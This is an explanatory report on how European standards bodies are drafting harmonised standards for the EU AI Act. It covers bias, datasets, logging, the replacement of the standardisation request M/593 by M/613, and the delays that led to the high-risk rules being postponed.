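M/593 lists bias under datasets, as something providers need procedures for. The Commission's December 2022 draft mentioned biases and other shortcomings in data, and the adopted version added "potential for proxy discrimination". This happens when a system uses a harmless-looking fact, such as a postcode, that closely tracks a protected one, such as ethnicity. Removing ethnicity from the dataset does not solve the problem, so someone has to decide which correlations are acceptable.

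Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias*, doubted that standards bodies are suited to such decisions. They accepted that technical standards have advantages, including expertise and greater legal certainty for companies. But they argued that bias and fairness are contested even among technical experts, and that what is fair depends on the setting. A standard could easily be too vague to help anyone or too prescriptive to suit the many uses of AI. They thought the technical report and technical specification on data and bias that JTC 21 had already published avoided the question.

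They also raised a problem of legitimacy. Experts who decide for themselves what counts as unacceptable bias are making a political choice that the legislature left open, but if they wait for companies, civil society and others to agree, they may wait forever, because the methods for finding and reducing bias are unsettled. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) had a related worry about M/593. The Commission wanted the public interest to have a prominent role, but ICCL found it unclear how the Commission would check this when some participants' business models may not serve that interest.

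As part of its response, the Commission told CEN and CENELEC in a revised draft request of January 2025 to gather expertise in fundamental rights and data protection. The draft, which Davis and Schmidt welcomed, also set clearer limits on the use of international standards. The instruction on fundamental rights was already in the December 2022 draft. Some of this expertise reached the committee. In September 2024 ETUC mentioned contributions from Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, on human oversight in relation to trustworthiness and risk management.

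The Commission also relies on its power to review the finished standards. It told the Ombudsman that it would use experts from its AI Office and the Joint Research Centre to assess whether the standards give the level of protection the law requires. Even after the Commission has published a standard's reference, Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference. But the Commission says it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows EU law and the proper procedure.

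This does protect against a standard that contradicts the law. It does less to address Davis and Schmidt's objection, because Article 10 requires "appropriate" measures against bias without specifying which measures are appropriate. The Commission could accept either of two quite different standards, and the committee would still choose between them.

Working Group 3 seems to have dealt with this partly by concentrating on process. The headings in Davenport's outline cover assessing, measuring and reducing bias, and none refers to a maximum acceptable level. That is sensible for a standard that must work for both recruitment software and medical devices, but it leaves much of the judgement about fairness to the company that builds the system.

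## The 2025 amendment and what it changed for Working Group 3

In June 2025 the European Commission replaced M/593 with a new request, M/613, written for the final AI Act. It kept the same ten subjects and did not change any working group's remit. Two other developments affected Working Group 3 more. JTC 21 split the trustworthiness framework into separate standards under Working Group 4, and CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to finish the late drafts.

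### Why the Commission replaced M/593

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Commission could now request harmonised standards, which had to follow the final text of the Act instead of the 2021 proposal.

CEN and CENELEC told the European Commission in September 2024 that the work was significantly delayed. The Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* of 14 January 2025 describes the task as technically complex and new. Nobody had yet developed detailed specifications, such as test methods, for risks to fundamental rights within the EU's product safety system.

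In January 2025 the Commission meant only to amend M/593. By 23 June, when it adopted decision C(2025) 3871, there were so many changes that it repealed M/593 and replaced it with M/613. CEN and CENELEC still call M/613 an amendment. In practice it works like one, because they continued the same projects and only had to update their work programme.

### Two versions of the deadline

The decision gives CEN and CENELEC until 31 August 2025 to deliver the standards, just under ten weeks after the European Commission adopted it. That September, Danish Standards told the Council of the EU in a presentation that the new deadline was August 2026.

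The later date makes more sense. The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and M/613 doesn't expire until 28 February 2027. CEN and CENELEC also had two months to submit their updated work programme, so under the earlier deadline the programme would have been due at about the same time as the finished standards. They had already said publicly that they would need longer, and *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported in April that they expected to complete the work in 2026.

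The Commission may have copied the date from its January draft, which also gave 31 August 2025. The adopted text contains at least one other slip, a reference to a 2019 decision where it clearly means M/593. But it gives the 2025 deadline twice, and no published correction has turned up. CEN and CENELEC would have missed either date for most of the standards, since the first standard appeared only in July 2026.

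### What changed in the annexes

Annex I lists the same ten subjects as M/593, but the Commission now asks for harmonised standards on them. It also rewrote Annex II, which sets out what the standards must contain.

For most subjects the new Annex II is brief. The standards have to "comprehensively cover all elements" of the relevant article of the AI Act, which is Article 10 for data and Article 12 for logging. M/593 had mentioned proxy discrimination, but M/613 doesn't mention bias and leaves it to Article 10. Working Group 3 therefore has to check its drafts on datasets and bias against the Act itself.

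This caused a small problem because "all elements", read literally, includes Article 10(5), which Working Group 3 had left out. That paragraph permits the use of sensitive personal data to correct bias. The EU legislature has since put the permission in a new Article 4a and extended it to other providers and to deployers (organisations that use AI systems), so the question may no longer matter much.

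The Commission was more specific about accuracy. Providers must choose and declare metrics, measure them reliably, and validate them. Where justified, the standards should also provide metrics for particular kinds of AI system. This gives Working Group 3 a clear reason to continue its work on evaluating vision and language systems, although Working Group 4 is responsible for the main accuracy standard.

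Under another rule, drafters cannot claim that a clause covers a legal requirement if it only refers to another standard that deals with that requirement. Working Group 3's dataset draft may still refer to the bias draft, for example, but it must state which requirements it leaves out. A company that followed only the dataset standard would have a presumption of conformity for part of Article 10 and would need the bias standard for the rest.

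In February 2024, JTC 21 expected the revised request to cover sustainability and generative AI as well, but neither became a subject of it. Annex II mentions environmental protection among the public interests that the standards should protect, but doesn't request a standard on it or mention generative AI. Work on both still continued. By November 2025, according to ETUC, the committee had approved a proposal for a European standard on the environmental impact of AI, under Working Group 4. SC 42 was adding generative AI to two of its basic standards on terms and concepts.

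M/613 changed the content and timing of the work. The Commission addressed it to CEN and CENELEC without naming JTC 21 or any of its groups, so JTC 21 still decided which group did the work.

### The trustworthiness framework becomes five standards

In 2024 the trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229, was a single draft. By November 2025 JTC 21 had approved scopes for two parts. The first covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and the second covered accuracy and robustness. JTC 21 divided the framework again in 2026, and it now has five parts.

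| Part of prEN 18229 | Matching subject in M/613 | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Logging | 3. Record keeping | Enquiry draft, May 2026 |
| 2. Transparency | 4. Transparency | German draft edition dated January 2027 |
| 3. Human oversight | 5. Human oversight | German draft published 7 August 2026 |
| 4. Accuracy | 6. Accuracy | Project started 4 August 2026 |
| 5. Robustness | 7. Robustness | Project started 4 August 2026 |

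Working Group 4 is responsible for all five. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists it as responsible for logging, and DIN's project pages do the same for human oversight, accuracy and robustness. DIN's page for Part 2 still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", although it describes transparency. The new title is on the *AI trustworthiness framework* page of StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that supports standards experts.

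JTC 21 has not published its reasons for the second split. The five parts match subjects 3 to 7 of the request in the same order, which should make it easier to show which standard supports which article. Separate parts can also progress at different speeds. In December 2025 ETUC expected accuracy and robustness to go to Enquiry on 11 February 2026, but DIN dates the start of the separate projects to August. Accuracy and robustness would probably have delayed logging if all three had stayed in one document.

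Working Group 3 could still contribute to these subjects. When the framework was still one document, StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, invited people to join through either Working Group 4 or Working Group 3. Working Group 4 writes the general requirements for robustness, but Working Group 3 kept its own robustness project, ISO/IEC 24029-3, which explains how to choose and apply statistical methods for assessing neural networks.

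### Two standards on logging

Logging is harder to divide this way, because both groups are writing requirements on the same subject.

Working Group 3's document is ISO/IEC 24970, a joint project with SC 42. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* confirms that Working Group 3 is the drafting group on the European side. The document covers "common capabilities, requirements and a supporting information model" for logging events in AI systems, and is meant for use with a risk management system. An information model is an agreed structure for the records. For recruitment software, it might specify how to record the time of each ranking and the version of the AI model that produced it.

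Working Group 4's document is prEN 18229-1. According to iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*, it contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for logging. It is mainly for organisations "placing on the market or putting into service" AI systems, a phrase from EU product law.

Their scopes therefore overlap, and neither explains how the two documents fit together. The European standard will probably set out what a provider must do to comply with Article 12, and the international one will supply technical detail. JTC 21 has a good reason to have both, because M/613 requires international texts to be compatible with the Act. The European standard also can't simply refer to ISO/IEC 24970, because JTC 21 couldn't then claim that the standard itself covers the requirements.

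However, the two documents are meant to serve similar legal purposes. iTeh Standards' *M/613* lists the international draft among those written for the Commission's request, so JTC 21 was not treating it only as background reading. If the Commission eventually cites both, companies will need to know whether following one is enough.

The committee's August 2024 dashboard listed Working Group 3's project as the main document for record keeping. Working Group 4 has since put logging in the title of its own standard, so Working Group 3 now shares the subject. This is the clearest change to its work in this period, and it came from JTC 21, not M/613.

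### Speeding up the late drafts

By September 2025, CEN, CENELEC and the JTC 21 secretariat had taken modest first measures, shortening administrative steps and assigning more resources. They also asked national standards bodies to send better comments and support new experts. Danish Standards told the Council working party that many people had joined without experience of writing standards, and that reaching consensus took time.

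The Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all of the two organisations' standards work, then took two stronger decisions. On 30 September they postponed any new project not directly linked to the Commission's request. A working group has to finish dealing with the Enquiry comments on its requested standards before it can start a new project. Working Group 3 therefore could not start new projects until it had done this for the drafts on datasets and bias, which were both still far from Enquiry.

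The boards made the second decision at a joint meeting on 14–16 October. They asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard without a Formal Vote if the Enquiry result was positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target for making the standards available.

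Neither CEN-CENELEC nor ETUC names the six drafts. The quality management standard was probably not among them, since Working Group 2 agreed on its text during the same week. That leaves at least seven possible drafts. Those on datasets and bias are likely candidates, because Working Group 3 did not expect even a working draft of either standard before December.

The decision moved some of the writing from the working groups to the small drafting group, but the working groups kept their projects. The drafting group would return each text to the responsible working group "for information and final comments", and the text would then go to Enquiry as usual. In December ETUC still listed datasets and bias under Working Group 3 and said that the dataset project needed more contributions, so there is no sign that the group had lost either standard.

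The European Commission supported the measures at JTC 21's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November. Its representatives blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. This fits with Danish Standards' account, because a committee can have many new members and still lack specialists in, say, measuring bias. The Commission also promised to assess all the requested standards before they went to Enquiry, so that drafters would learn of legal problems earlier.

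Some experts in the working groups objected. ETUC reported that they had "expressed concerns" but did not say what these were. In response, the committee's chair prepared an implementation plan with the convenors and project leaders. CEN and CENELEC defended the package as exceptional and temporary. They said they had consulted the EU-funded organisations that represent groups such as consumers and workers, and pointed out that the Enquiry would remain open to everyone.

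Skipping the Formal Vote is the more serious of the two changes. If CEN and CENELEC skip it, they will deal with the Enquiry comments only in the next version of the standard, which JTC 21 would start preparing immediately after publication. A national body could find a mistake and still see it published. The small drafting group is less risky if the working groups get enough time to read its drafts.

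### Where the drafts stand in late 2026

Working Group 2 produced the first standard to complete the process, EN 18286, which sets requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems. DIN confirms that the group was responsible for it. The standard's Enquiry closed on 22 January 2026. The iTeh Standards catalogue records the end of a formal approval vote on 11 June, so CEN and CENELEC apparently did not use the shortcut. They adopted the standard on 12 July, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it as the first published in support of the AI Act.

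According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, the Commission cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), an article on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es, reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October and describes EN 18286 as the first harmonised standard of its kind. No Working Group 3 document had therefore been cited in the Official Journal by mid-October.

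Working Group 3's drafts are at very different stages.

| Draft | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | Enquiry closed 10 February 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating computer vision systems | Draft available by May 2026 |
| prEN 18288 | Types of computer vision task | Working draft, December 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 23281 and 23282 | Language processing tasks and their evaluation | Committee drafts, December 2025 |
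| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Robustness of neural networks | International ballot open, December 2025 |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | Working draft expected by early 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Working draft expected by early 2026 |

The computer vision standard, prEN 18281, is the most advanced of the group's purely European projects. The 56-page draft specifies how to measure the quality of a system's results, for example how often software misses a tumour in a scan. It also sets requirements for applying the metrics and for the technical resources needed for an evaluation. It was still a working draft in December 2025 but had probably reached Enquiry by May 2026.

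The standards on datasets and bias are the group's most important contributions to the Commission's request, but their current stage is unclear. Neither was among the drafts that iTeh Standards listed under M/613 in May, although that list was incomplete. They were certainly behind the main drafts of other groups. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), from Working Group 2, went to Enquiry in May. So did Working Group 5's cybersecurity standard, more than eight months after the due date given in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. Working Group 5 had rewritten much of its draft after the Commission found that the draft did not yet meet the conditions for a harmonised standard.

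These delays also contributed to a change in the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the rules for high-risk systems should apply only once standards and other support were available. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU instead set fixed dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026. The rules apply from 2 December 2027, rather than 2 August 2026, to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment. They apply from 2 August 2028, rather than 2 August 2027, to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The legislators gave the late standards as one reason for the postponement, along with delays in setting up national authorities.

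Under the new regulation, further delays to the standards will not automatically postpone the rules again. iTeh Standards forecasts that ISO/IEC 24970 will be published on 14 June 2027, more than three months after M/613 expires, so the Commission may have to extend the request. A company that sells recruitment software would have less than six months from publication to apply the standard before the rules take effect.
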